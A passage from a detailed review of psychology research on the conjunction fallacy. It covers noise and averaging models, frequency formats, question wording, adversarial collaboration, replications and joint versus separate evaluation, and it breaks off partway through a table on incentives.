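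Suppose that 9 of the 10 bank tellers are feminists. With the same noise, her count of feminist bank tellers averages 17.2, a little below the 18 for all bank tellers. Individual counts vary, so she will sometimes rate the conjunction higher, but less than half the time. The average error rate in this first model can never exceed 50%, whereas 85% of people chose the conjunction in the plain Linda problem.

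In their 2016 article, Costello and Watts therefore let conjunctions have more noise than single statements, since the person has to check two things about each case. If d is 0.15 for the conjunction, she recognises 7.65 of the 9 women on average and wrongly includes 13.65 of the other 91. Her estimate is now 0.213, higher than her 0.18 for the component, so most pairs of estimates will contain an error. In general, if c is the true probability of the conjunction and e the extra noise, the conjunction comes out higher on average when

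e(1 − 2c) > (1 − 2d)(p − c)

For Linda, the left side is 0.05 × 0.82 = 0.041 and the right side is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The right side is small when the conjunction is nearly as probable as its less likely part. Costello and Watts use this to explain Mr. F. and Mr. G. A man's age is related to his own risk of a heart attack but not to another man's, so the conjunction stays close in probability to its less likely part only when both events concern the same man.

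Costello and Watts's theory predicts that reducing noise will reduce the error. They expect less noise when people answer with counts, give a number for each statement instead of ranking the list, or judge simple events without a story. In 34 of 36 comparisons in their data on Irish weather, people who gave counts differed less from one another than people who gave probabilities.

Averaging repeated judgements also reduces noise, but it doesn't remove bias. If the woman with 100 memories makes each estimate afresh with equal noise, she breaks the rule about 38% of the time, and averaging 25 estimates of each statement lowers the rate to about 17%. With the extra noise, her single estimates break the rule about 73% of the time, and averaging 25 of them makes an error almost certain, because the averages settle near 0.18 and 0.213.

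When Nilsson, Winman and colleagues had people judge everything twice, the averaged judgements contained more conjunction errors than the single ones. That fits the averaging account, in which random variation hides errors. Costello and Watts reply that people round their answers, so single estimates often tie, and averaging two estimates breaks the ties. Their simulation of the experiment, with equal noise and rounding, produced 19% errors in averages and 16% in single judgements.

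Direct tests of the link between noise and errors have given conflicting results. Costello and Watts estimated d for each of 66 people and found that noisier people made more errors, with a correlation of 0.57. But they calculated d from the same estimates in which they counted the errors, which may have contributed to the correlation. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny measured how much people's estimates changed when they answered again and found almost no correlation with errors, though they had only 29 participants.

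### The predictions compared

Some entries in this table come from the theorists themselves, such as the prediction that counts should help under the misunderstanding account. Others are inferences from how each account works.

| Remedy | Representativeness and set cues | Nested sets | Misunderstanding | Averaging the parts | Probability plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, with both statements in view | Helps | Helps if the inclusion is visible | Helps | No effect | Helps somewhat |
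| Counts, with one statement per judge | Little effect | Little effect | Helps | No effect | Helps somewhat |
| Both statements side by side, in the usual wording | Helps a little | Helps only if the judge sees the inclusion | May mislead | No effect | No effect |
| A probability for each part first | Helps | Helps if it brings the sets to mind | Little effect | No effect unless something else does the multiplying | Little effect |
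| Diagram of the sets, with percentages | Helps | Helps | Helps with "and" and "bank teller" | No effect | Little effect |
| Unambiguous wording | Helps if it draws attention to sets | Helps if it shows the inclusion | Removes the error | No effect | Little effect |
| Averaging repeated judgements | No effect | No effect | No effect | More errors | Removes part of the error |

If errors fall when people see both statements and answer with counts, that is weak evidence for any one account, because four of the five allow for it. Testing people who see only one statement is more useful. If counts still help them, the benefit can't come from comparing the sets, and clearer meaning or lower noise becomes the better explanation.

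### What a fitted model can show about causes

Researchers have also tried to choose between the accounts by fitting formulas to people's answers. Costello and Watts fitted the extended noise model to Fisk and Pidgeon's results for 29 conjunctions. With d = 0.05 and extra noise of 0.015, the simulated error rates were within 3.9 percentage points of the real ones on average. The model fitted less well for answers that put the conjunction above both of its parts, which made up 9.1% of the real answers and 1.5% of the simulated ones.

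Nobody can observe what share of a person's memories fit both statements, so the program picked whichever value best reproduced each error rate. That gave it 29 adjustable numbers to fit 29 results. Costello and Watts reply that the rules of probability kept each number within a range of about 0.15, so the model could have failed. They also say they aimed to show that the model can match the results, not that it predicts them in detail.

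A model's failure to fit the data is more informative than its success, because different processes can produce the same numbers. Error rates well above 50% rule out the noise model with equal noise, and rates well below 50% are hard to reconcile with averaging. Probability theory requires that the probabilities of A and of B add up to the same total as those of "A and B" and "A or B". Costello and Watts found that people's weather estimates came within 0.007 of this on average. But averaging predicts the same equality if the weight people give the lower part when judging "and" equals the weight they give the higher part when judging "or". With parts of 0.9 and 0.1 and a weight of 0.8, the estimates are 0.26 for "and" and 0.74 for "or", which add up to 1, as the parts do. Costello and Watts acknowledge this, and now rely on smaller departures from the rule that they think averaging can't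 explain.

A good fit to an averaging model is not decisive either. Sundh and Denrell's *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates* shows that a weighted average can come close to the best estimate available to someone who knows the component probabilities only roughly. Answers that look like averages might therefore come from people reasoning well with uncertain figures.

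*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) describes a model that closely resembles the noise model. It proposes that people recall a few cases and then correct for having so few by moving their estimate away from the extremes. If someone thinks of 8 cases and adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no, her estimates average (8p + 1) / 10, or 0.8p + 0.1, which is exactly the noise formula with d = 0.1. In the noise model she misreads her memories, while in the Bayesian Sampler she reads them perfectly and makes a sensible adjustment. Average estimates for single statements therefore could not distinguish the two models.

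Changing the supposed cause of the error might distinguish the two explanations. If a person thought of 98 cases and made the same adjustment, her average estimate for a probability of 0.10 would fall from 0.18 to 0.108. If she were instead misreading one memory in ten, it would stay at 0.18 however many she recalled.

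## Asking for counts instead of probabilities

Asking for counts cut conjunction errors from 65% to 25% in the 1983 health survey, but Tversky and Kahneman did not report trying it on the Linda problem. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler tried it in 1988. In one version, people ranked eight statements about Linda, including both components and the conjunction, by probability. In the other, people wrote how many of 100 women like Linda each of the same statements applied to.

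Fiedler also compared ranks with counts on six other problems. According to Hertwig and Gigerenzer, error rates averaged 73% with ranks and 23% with counts. In a second experiment with five problems, the averages were 70% and 25%. On the Linda problem alone, the error rates for the count versions were 22% and 17%, and it made no difference whether the group was a round number of women or an awkward one such as 168. Fiedler also directed people's attention to the conjunction rule before they began, but this had no effect.

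### The evidence that counts remove the error

In a count version of the Linda problem, Hertwig and Gigerenzer replaced Linda with 200 women in an opinion poll who were single and very bright, had majored in philosophy, and so on. They asked how many of the 200 were bank tellers, how many were active feminists and how many were both. None of the 20 students they tested at the University of Munich made a conjunction error.

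This is the lowest error rate found with counts on the Linda problem, but a sample of 20 people is too small to show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate were 14%, about one in twenty groups of that size would still make no errors. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the same question to 23 students in Salzburg, three of them (13%) made the error. With counts, 13% of people made the error on the health survey problem and 9% on a problem about the tennis player Boris Becker, compared with 63% and 58% with probabilities.

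Some people make the error even when they give counts and can see both questions. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave 31 people both of the 1983 questions about seven-letter words in a novel, and eight of them (26%) expected more words ending in "ing" than words with "n" in sixth place.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested their view that "probable" misleads people and "how many" does not by asking students to explain the key word in the problem to an imaginary non-native speaker of German. The 20 students who had given counts offered 55 paraphrases of "frequency", and all but one had to do with number, such as "how often" or "percentage". Another 18 students, who had ranked the statements by probability, offered 39 paraphrases of "probability". Only seven of these were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Of the 15 students in this group who made the conjunction error, 12 gave no mathematical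 paraphrase. However, the students explained the word after they had answered, so some may have chosen a meaning that fitted their answer.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer also reduced errors without using counts. They gave Linda's life story another use by having some students rate how well she matched their idea of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller before ranking the same statements by probability. Errors fell from 88% to 59%. Among students who thought aloud as they worked, errors fell from 82% to 27%, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer have no explanation for the larger drop.

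The thinking aloud also showed that people can obey the conjunction rule for the wrong reason. Of the students who had rated Linda first, sixteen ranked the conjunction as the least probable statement. Five of these sixteen mentioned that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers. Seven said that nobody could be both a bank teller and a feminist, a belief about the world that has nothing to do with the rule.

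### Ranking and estimating

Fiedler's count version changed more than the word "probability". It had people think of 100 women, which the ranking version did not, and give numbers instead of a ranking. Either change could have lowered the error rate even if counting itself did not help.

People make fewer conjunction errors when they give numbers instead of ranks, even when the numbers are probabilities. Hertwig and Chase (1998), in *Many reasons or just one*, compared the two ways of answering the Linda problem in three studies with 460 students and members of the public. Errors were about 30 percentage points less common when people estimated probabilities than when they ranked them. Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that Erdfelder, Bröder and Brandt found a gap of about the same size between ranking and estimating frequencies.

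Ties may explain part of the gap, but Hertwig and Chase propose that people also think differently in the two tasks. In their account, people rank the statements by comparing them in pairs to see which one Linda's description favours, but estimate by giving each statement a number and using some rule to combine the numbers for the components.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer used these results to split the effect of asking for counts into two parts. In 17 groups from ten studies in which people ranked the Linda statements by probability, the median error rate was 87%, compared with 17% for people who estimated counts. About 30 points of this 70-point difference come from estimating instead of ranking, and about 40 from everything else that changed. The 17% is uncertain because it is the median of only five results. One of the five was an 85% error rate found by Jones, Jones and Frisch, who did not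 publish their exact wording and may have asked for percentages.

In two experiments, Wedell and Moro varied the answer mode and the wording separately, and each person worked under all the conditions. People either chose between statements or estimated a number, and the questions were worded in terms of either probability or frequency. The problems offered three options, a format they had checked to make sure that few people misread the component. Estimating produced fewer errors than choosing, but changing from probability to frequency wording made no difference. People also made fewer errors when both components were likely than when one was likely and the other unlikely, and estimating helped most when both were likely.

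It didn't matter whether people chose or estimated first, so habits from one task do not seem to have carried over to the other. But people who saw both wordings may have started to treat "how many" and "how probable" as the same question, which would hide any benefit of counts. In the comparisons by Fiedler and by Hertwig and Gigerenzer, different people saw each wording.

### Stating the size of the group

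Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested whether the remaining benefit came from the reference group or from the word "frequency". They randomly assigned 98 Salzburg students to four versions of the Linda problem, all of which asked for estimates.

| Who the text described | What the students estimated | Conjunction errors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 women in an opinion poll, all like Linda | How many of the 200 are bank tellers, and so on ("__ of 200") | 13% (3 of 23) |
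| Linda, then 200 women who fit her description | The same | 20% (5 of 25) |
| Linda, then an unstated number of women who fit her description | How many of these women are bank tellers, and so on ("__ of __") | 16% (4 of 25) |
| 200 women in an opinion poll, from whom chance picked Linda | The probability that Linda is a bank teller, and so on | 67% (16 of 24) |

Leaving out the size of the group did not increase errors, and adding a group to the probability question reduced them only slightly. Hertwig and Gigerenzer concluded that, apart from the switch to estimates, the most important change was replacing "probability" with "frequency". But the version without a stated size still had the blanks "__ of __", so the students had to supply a group size themselves. The question writer therefore doesn't have to choose the number, but people may still need one.

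Sloman, Over and colleagues (2003) tested the nested-sets account in *Frequency illusions and other fallacies* by putting seven filler statements between the components and the conjunction in the Linda problem, which made the relation between them harder to see. According to Neace and colleagues in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure*, counts then had no significant advantage over probabilities. This agrees with the account but is hard to reconcile with Fiedler's results, because his list of eight statements also included fillers and only about a fifth of the people who gave counts made the error.

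### Five experiments on the reference group

Neace and colleagues ran five experiments to separate the effect of asking for counts from the effect of the reference group. Introductory psychology students read a description of Linda and judged three statements: that she was a bank teller, that she was a feminist and that she was both. Each student saw one version, with no filler statements. The table gives the percentage who made a conjunction error.

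| Experiment | People | Ranked by probability | Estimated probabilities | Gave counts | Gave counts in "__ out of __" blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 88% | 56% | 57% | – |
| 2 | 108 | 82% | 71% | – | 33% |
| 3 | 236 | 79% | 60% | 56% | 36% |
| 4, with a reference group | 193 in both rows | 74% | 33% | 31% | – |
| 4, without a reference group | | 71% | 68% | 60% | – |
| 5 | 182 | – | 41% | 42% | – |

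In Experiment 1, all three versions mentioned 100 women like Linda. People who estimated probabilities made as many errors as people who gave counts, and both made far fewer than people who ranked. Neace and colleagues took this to mean that counts had looked better in earlier studies because only the count versions had supplied a group.

Experiment 2 seemed to contradict this. Neace and colleagues changed the count version so that people filled in blanks, as in "__ out of __ are bank tellers", which is close to the format Hertwig and Gigerenzer had used. People made less than half as many errors with counts as with probability estimates.

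Neace and colleagues then tested both count versions in Experiment 3. The plain question again did no better than probability estimates, while the version with blanks reduced errors from 56% to 36%. They argue that having to write "out of 100" on every line keeps reminding people that all the answers refer to the same 100 women. They acknowledge that they can't completely rule out a benefit from the counts themselves.

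Experiment 4 tested the reference group by including it in only half the versions. In those versions, the probability question asked about a woman picked at random from 100 women like Linda. Including the group cut errors by 35 points for people estimating probabilities and by 29 points for people giving counts. It had no effect on people who ranked, so adding "100 women like Linda" to a ranking question is unlikely to help much.

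The count question without a group asked people to imagine other women like Linda and say how many of them were bank tellers, feminists and both. This is a strange request, since people can't tell whether 10 is many or few. One participant used the US census to get a group of about 3 million people, and another wrote that a specific number would have been useful. People might also have imagined a different number of women when counting bank tellers than when counting feminist bank tellers, in which case their answers need not obey the conjunction rule.

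Using a group of 100 could have made the probability question look better than it was, because 5% and 5 out of 100 are the same number. Experiment 5 therefore used groups of 50, 100 and 279 women. Error rates ranged from 40% to 46% with counts and from 35% to 44% with probabilities, and group size made no significant difference to either.

Experiments 1, 3, 4 and 5 compared plain counts with probability estimates when both versions had a reference group. The error rates never differed by more than four percentage points. Together the four comparisons cover more than 400 people, which is enough to rule out anything like the 50-point advantage Fiedler found, but not an advantage of five points.

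### How people explained their answers

Neace and colleagues asked the participants in Experiments 2 and 4 to explain in writing how they reached their answers. Two raters who did not know the study's purpose sorted the explanations.

In Experiment 2, 39 people gave counts. Only two described reasoning about sets, ten described judging how similar Linda was to a type, and 27 described something else. Yet 26 of the 39 obeyed the conjunction rule, so at least 24 people obeyed it without describing reasoning about sets.

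Experiment 4 had similar results. Of about 60 people who gave counts, about 20 mentioned the group of women but only about three mentioned the conjunction rule. People who ranked the statements mentioned the rule more often (about 17 of nearly 70), even though nearly three-quarters of them made the error.

Neace and colleagues infer that asking for counts makes people less likely to judge by resemblance but does not improve their reasoning about probability. If so, a person who has just given coherent counts might make the conjunction error on the next question that asks for a probability.

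Neace and colleagues acknowledge that the written explanations are weak evidence of what people were thinking when they answered. One participant wrote that there can't be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, then added, "I didn't think of that earlier". Her explanation counts as use of the rule, although she thought of the rule only when asked to explain her answer. Explanations were still related to errors. In Experiment 4, 71% of the people who described judging by resemblance made the error, compared with 31% of those who mentioned the rule.

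### Working out a conjunction from given figures

Counts have a good reputation largely because they help people solve problems about what a positive medical test means. In a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, 4% of people solved such problems when the figures were probabilities and 24% when they were counts. In *How general is the natural frequency effect* (2024), Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss tested whether counts also help people calculate the probability of a conjunction.

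Researchers gave 335 students in Bavaria problems that included all the necessary figures. In one problem, 2% of women who go for routine breast screening have cancer, and 80% of those with cancer test positive. The probability that a woman has cancer and tests positive is therefore 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6%. In the count version, 200 of 10,000 women have cancer and 160 of those 200 test positive, so the answer is 160 out of 10,000. Some students read the figures in a short text, while others saw them in a two-by-two table or one of three diagrams.

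Counts helped with some layouts and hurt with others. They helped most in a double tree, a diagram that splits the women by illness from the top and by test result from the bottom. Stegmüller and colleagues' statistical model implies that counts multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about five in the double tree and divided them by about four in the two-by-two table.

The difference probably comes from how much work each layout leaves to the reader. A double tree with probabilities doesn't show the 1.6%, so the reader has to multiply to get it. The same tree with counts shows the 160 and the 10,000. A table of probabilities shows the 1.6% in one of its cells, but with a table of counts the reader has to find two numbers and combine them.

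For the short text, counts did slightly better in the raw percentages, but probabilities did better once Stegmüller and colleagues allowed for differences between the students.

Stegmüller and colleagues measured whether students calculated correctly, not whether they made conjunction errors, and gave them all the figures they needed. People answering the Linda problem have no figures, so these results explain little about why counts reduce errors there. The results are more relevant to a form that shows people known figures and asks them to work out a conjunction, where the best format depends on the layout.

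### What made the count questions easier

Answering with numbers instead of ranks accounts for part of the improvement that Fiedler found. Adding a reference group accounts for more of it, at least among people who give numbers. Researchers still disagree about whether asking "how many" reduces errors beyond these two changes. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found an error rate of 13% with counts and 67% with probabilities when both versions had a group of 200 women, but Neace and colleagues found almost no difference between plain counts and probabilities.

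Part of the conflict may come from a difference in the questions that neither team set out to test. Some versions asked whether statements about Linda were true, such as "Linda is a bank teller". Others asked about the women in the group, such as how many were bank tellers. The error rates below are from Neace and colleagues' versions with a reference group, sorted by which kind of question they asked.

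| | Statements about Linda | Questions about women in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probabilities | 56%, 71%, 60% | 33%, 41% |
| Gave counts | 57%, 56% | 31%, 42% |
| Gave counts in blanks | – | 33%, 36% |

Errors were less common when the question was about the women, whether people gave counts or probabilities. The blanks may have had no effect of their own, because the wording also changed from "Linda is a bank teller" to "are bank tellers", and plain counts did about as well with that change. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's comparison also changed more than the word "probability", since their count version asked about 200 women and their probability version about Linda. Their 67% is close to the rates Neace and colleagues found for probability questions about Linda.

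This reading rests on comparing different experiments, whose groups may have differed in other ways, and some results don't fit it. Fiedler's count question kept the statements about Linda and produced only about 20% errors, whereas Neace and colleagues found 57% with nearly the same question. Asking for counts of women also failed to reduce errors in Experiment 4 when the question gave no number. And on similar count questions, Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students, who read the problem in German, made far fewer errors (0% to 20%) than Neace and colleagues' students (31% to 46%). The language, the students or small differences in wording could be responsible.

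None of these researchers tried a probability question with blanks, such as "There are __ chances out of 100 that a woman picked at random from this group is a bank teller". People answering it would estimate a probability, but with the same group and layout as people who give counts. If they made as few errors as people who give counts, the group and the layout would explain the benefit of counts. If they made many more, Hertwig and Gigerenzer would have better evidence that people go wrong because of the language of probability.

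## Judging statements separately or side by side

In the count experiments on the Linda problem, the same people estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers. A researcher can test how much this joint evaluation helped them by keeping the counts but asking one group about bank tellers and another about feminist bank tellers. If people obey the conjunction rule when they answer both questions, but the averages of separate groups break it, then being able to compare the two reduces the errors.

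When separate groups judge the two statements, a researcher can compare only the groups' averages, which a few odd answers can distort. Suppose nine people in ten estimate that 5 of 100 women like Linda are feminist bank tellers, and the tenth misunderstands the question and writes 95. The average is 14, which looks like a conjunction error if another group's average estimate for bank tellers is 10. Equal averages don't prove that people would follow the conjunction rule either, because high and low guesses can cancel out.

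### Counts from separate groups

Kahneman and Tversky made this comparison in 1996, in a reply to Gigerenzer, who had argued that counts can reduce and even eliminate errors of judgement. Three groups of students estimated how many women who fitted Linda's description were in certain categories. The first group estimated the number of bank tellers, "bank tellers and active feminists" and high school teachers. The second estimated only bank tellers and high school teachers, and the third only "bank tellers and active feminists" and high school teachers. The high school teachers were a filler item and not part of the test.

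Mellers and colleagues report that most people who judged all three items obeyed the conjunction rule. In a comparison of the other two groups, the average for the conjunction was significantly higher than the average for bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people who give counts still judge by representativeness. Seeing both items gives them a cue to the rule, and counts make the cue easier to notice.

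Hertwig thought the wording was to blame. In 1983 the conjunction was "is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", but the count version joined two nouns, "bank tellers and active feminists", which a reader can take to mean everyone in either group. In an unpublished 1997 study, he asked 90 students in Munich to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. Those who judged "bank tellers" gave an average of 132. Those who judged "bank tellers and active feminists" gave an average of 337, and 30% of them asked the experimenter whether the phrase meant the overlap or both groups together. With "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average was 125 and the conjunction effect disappeared.

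The median guesses in Munich were 95 for bank tellers, 250 for the "and" phrase and 23 for the "who are" phrase. With the "who are" wording, the median for feminist bank tellers was about a quarter of the other group's median for bank tellers. The averages didn't show this because a few guesses were very large.

### Hertwig and Kahneman test their disagreement together

Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run new experiments together, a method they called adversarial collaboration, with Mellers as arbiter and collecting the data. Kahneman accepted that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that the students in 1996 had misread it. He also objected to "who are", which he thought pushed people towards the right reading. Hertwig proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", an awkward phrase that is hard to read as covering everyone in either group. He predicted that this wording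 would remove the conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not.

Each participant judged one target item about Linda, estimating how many of 100 people like her it described, and one about James. James came from a Bohemian family, dropped out of college and travelled to Asia to learn crafts. His likely category was "artists" and his unlikely one "Republicans". After Experiment 1, each side could propose one more experiment, and the three experiments differed mainly in their fillers.

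| Average number out of 100 people like Linda | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no filler | Experiment 3: five fillers, ranked before estimating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |

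In Experiment 1, with about 108 Ohio State students in each group, the results for the Linda problem supported Kahneman. Every conjunction except "feminists who are bank tellers" scored significantly higher than "bank tellers", including "feminist bank tellers", which contains no "and". Even a "who are" wording produced the effect, which neither man had expected. But the James problem showed no effect with any wording.

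Mellers and colleagues suspected that the fillers had affected the results. People rated the filler for James, "unemployed", as more common (55.3) than artists (41.0), which seemed to push the ratings for artists and Republicans closer together. Hertwig therefore proposed Experiment 2, which had no fillers, and its results matched his original predictions. The conjunction effect remained with "and" but disappeared with "and are" and "who are". The James problem and a third problem, about Bill the accountant, both showed this pattern. For James, "Republicans and artists" averaged 42.7, compared with 19.8 for Republicans and 20.0 for "Republicans and are artists".

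The numbers for Linda in Experiment 2 suggest how many people might have misread "and" as "or". Adding feminists to bank tellers and subtracting the overlap gives about 47 women who are feminists, bank tellers or both. If a third of the people who judged the "and" phrase answered about 47 and the rest answered about 22, the average would be 30, close to the actual 30.4. Roughly a third of the Munich students also asked what the phrase meant, though a student who asks may still settle on the right reading.

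Kahneman chose the design of Experiment 3. About 40 Berkeley students in each group ranked the target among five fillers, such as "psychiatric social workers" and "insurance people", and then estimated a number for each. The effect reappeared for both Linda and James, and it was no smaller with "and are" than with "and".

### What the fillers did

The fillers shouldn't matter to a question about one group of women, but they can lead participants to compare the two groups. In Experiment 1, about two-thirds of participants gave two numbers that added up to 100, as if every woman had to be either a high school teacher or in the other group, though the instructions didn't require this. A person who divides 100 women between high school teachers and bank tellers might write 75 and 25. If the other group is feminist bank tellers, which suits Linda better, the same person might write 60 and 40.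 These numbers reflect how well each label fits Linda relative to the other, rather than how many such women there are.

In both studies, conjunction effects appeared mainly among people whose answers added up to 100. In Experiment 1, when the answers did not add up to 100, the effect disappeared for "and" and "who are" but persisted for "and are". Only a third of the answers in Munich added up to 100, which may be why "who are" removed the effect there but not in Ohio.

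Hertwig and Kahneman agreed that fillers make people compare and that comparing makes conjunction effects more likely. They disagreed about what happens next. Hertwig pointed out that, between Experiments 2 and 3, the average for bank tellers dropped from 21.4 to 14.3 while those for "and are" and for feminists hardly moved. By choosing the fillers, he argued, a researcher can make the effect appear or disappear. (The students also came from a different university, so the fillers may not explain the whole drop.)

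Kahneman proposed that a filler encourages people to judge the conjunction by the kind of person it brings to mind, whereas a single item lets them attend to its exact wording. He admitted that he had thought of this only after seeing the results, and suggested ways to test it, such as distracting people while they judge "and are" on its own, which should bring the error back.

Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" is only one cause of the effect with counts, and that it played a smaller role in Experiments 1 and 3. Kahneman accepted that people override representativeness under some conditions, and said he was completely surprised that the effect disappeared with "and are".

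### The 2021 replication

Experiment 2 was the main evidence that clear wording can prevent conjunction errors when people see only one statement. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the design with 1,032 people recruited online in the United States. They preregistered their hypotheses and analyses, and left out the fillers so that nothing would prompt people to compare. Each person judged one item about Linda and one about James.

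| Average number out of 100 | Linda | James |
|---|---|---|
| Likely category (feminists, artists) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| Unlikely category (bank tellers, Republicans) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

For Linda, people estimated that about twice as many women fit the conjunction as were bank tellers, whichever wording they read. Estimates under the two wordings differed by less than one woman in 100. Chandrashekar and colleagues also tested whether "and are" could still have a small benefit, and found that any benefit was too small for the 2001 experiments to have had a good chance of detecting.

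This contradicts Experiment 2, and the difference is unlikely to be due to sampling error. It also poses a problem for both explanations of the fillers, because the effect appeared without any. The estimates for "and are" were similar in the two studies, at about 20 and 22, but the estimate for bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 9.9. The later study was done two decades afterwards with different people, so it isn't clear why they thought bank tellers so rare.

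The noise model described earlier does not easily explain a gap this large. To turn 9.9 into 19.6, the noise for the conjunction would have to exceed the noise for the component by at least about 0.1, far above the 0.015 that Costello and Watts needed for Fisk and Pidgeon's results.

The James result is harder to explain, because there was no conjunction effect and both conjunctions came out slightly below "Republicans". Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that people saw James as less typical of an artist than Linda was of a feminist. Earlier research found most errors when one component is likely and the other unlikely, and the two were much further apart for Linda. That may explain a weaker effect, but the averaging account still predicts some effect. The weights that reproduce Linda's 18.8 would give about 22 for "Republicans and artists", and no average of 18.4 and 36.2 can be as low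 as 15.2. The result is also a reason to be cautious about generalizing from Linda to other conjunctions, since a large share of the experiments use her.

### Why counts alone do not protect a single judgement

When a person estimates that 19 of 100 women like Linda are feminist bank tellers, the only number on the page to check that estimate against is the 100. To see that 19 is too many, she would have to think of all the bank tellers without being asked, estimate their number, and notice that the feminist bank tellers can't outnumber them.

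A filler such as "high school teachers" doesn't give people a larger group that includes the feminist bank tellers. The conjunction effect still appeared in Experiment 3, which gave people five other groups to compare with.

The representativeness and nested-sets accounts both predict this, and it is evidence against misunderstanding as the only cause. The experiments show that a large gap can remain when people give counts. They can't show whether counts reduce the gap compared with probabilities, because all of these separate groups gave counts.

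### How comparison makes a quantity usable

Research on prices gives a more general account of what people gain from seeing two things together. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students to imagine shopping for dinnerware at a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. The larger set was better because it had 31 intact pieces, including all those in the smaller set.

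| Average price students would pay | Smaller set (24 intact) | Larger set (31 intact, 9 broken) |
|---|---|---|
| Each student saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Each student saw both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

When students saw only one set, they offered over $9 less if it included seven extra usable pieces and nine broken ones. When they saw both sets, they offered slightly more for the larger one.

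Hsee explains this by what he calls evaluability, or how easily a feature can be judged in isolation. Few people know whether 31 pieces is a lot for a dinnerware set, but anyone can see that a set with broken saucers is damaged. Similarly, students who saw only one serving of ice cream offered $2.26 for seven ounces overflowing a small cup and $1.66 for eight ounces in a cup too big for it. Those who saw both offered more for the eight ounces, because they could compare the amounts as well as see how full each cup looked.

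The Linda problem has a similar structure, though this parallel is an inference that the dinnerware experiment did not test. The bank tellers include the feminist bank tellers, just as the larger set of dishes contains the smaller one. It is easy to judge how well a single label fits Linda, but harder to judge the size of a group without a second group to compare it with.

Seeing two options together can change how people judge them, even when neither option contains the other. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999), Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues describe two candidates for a programming job that used a special computer language. One had written 70 programs in the language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. People who saw only one candidate offered higher salaries to the one with better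 grades ($32,700 against $26,800), but people who saw both offered more to the one with more experience ($33,200 against $31,200).

Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a scale. Someone who judges options one after another may remember the earlier option and compare it with the current one. A questionnaire that asks about bank tellers on one page and feminist bank tellers several pages later therefore falls between the two ends. A pure test of separate evaluation requires a different group of people to judge each option.

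Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Hsee's studies with 403 people in a preregistered replication, *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"*. People who saw only one set of dinnerware again offered more if it was the smaller one, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Among people who saw both sets, the preference for the larger one was so small (0.09) that it could have been chance. In a 2025 talk at the psychology conference SIPS, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, a member of the team suggested that the explanation for the effect may therefore be wrong. The weak preference for the larger set matters less for conjunction errors, because the conjunction rule allows ties and a comparison only has to stop people from rating the smaller group higher.

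### When comparison is not enough

Students who see the two dinnerware lists together can read off that the plates and bowls are identical, so it is obvious that one set contains the other. The words "Linda is a bank teller" do not list the kinds of bank teller there are. In the plain Linda problem, 85% chose the conjunction with the component right beside it. A comparison helps only if it makes people notice the inclusion, and two statements that differ in how well they suit Linda also invite the wrong comparison. (Comparing two AI answers usually reveals no inclusion at all, because neither answer is part of the other.)

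People can give inconsistent estimates of closely related quantities even when the questions are on one page. After the main questions in the 2021 replication, participants estimated what percentage of people in the United States fitted the category they had judged, and then what percentage of women and of men did. For bank tellers, the average estimates were 8.6% of people, 21.5% of women and 9.9% of men. The figure for all people must lie between those for women and men, at about 16% if the sexes are equal in number, but participants' average estimate was lower than both. Chandrashekar and colleagues note that participants may have misunderstood the questions or answered each one without regard to the others.

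The order of the statements also matters. In *The Conjunction Effect*, Stolarz-Fantino, Fantino and colleagues (2003) described a man named Ralph to 211 students as compulsive and dull. The students rated how likely each statement on a list was, including that he is a building inspector, that he plays in a heavy-metal band, and that both are true. When the conjunction came last on the list, 31% made the conjunction error, compared with 57% when it came first. Both versions put all the statements on one sheet, so students could have gone back and changed their earlier answers.

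In another experiment, Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues told 450 students that there was an 80% chance that Bill was an accountant and a 20% chance that he played jazz, and asked how likely it was that both were true. The answer could not be above 20%, but 55% of the students gave a higher figure. They did not have to estimate either probability themselves, but they apparently did not realize that the smaller one was an upper limit.

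### Pay and discussion

If people make the error because they don't notice the inclusion, an incentive or a discussion with others might help them notice it. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, tested both ideas on 361 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, none of them psychology majors. All were asked to choose the more probable of the two statements about Linda. Some received $2 for any answer, while others were told that there was a correct answer and that it would earn them $4. Some worked alone, while others talked quietly in pairs or threes before answering individually.

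| Conjunction errors | $2 for any answer | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% (86 people) | 33% (94 people) |
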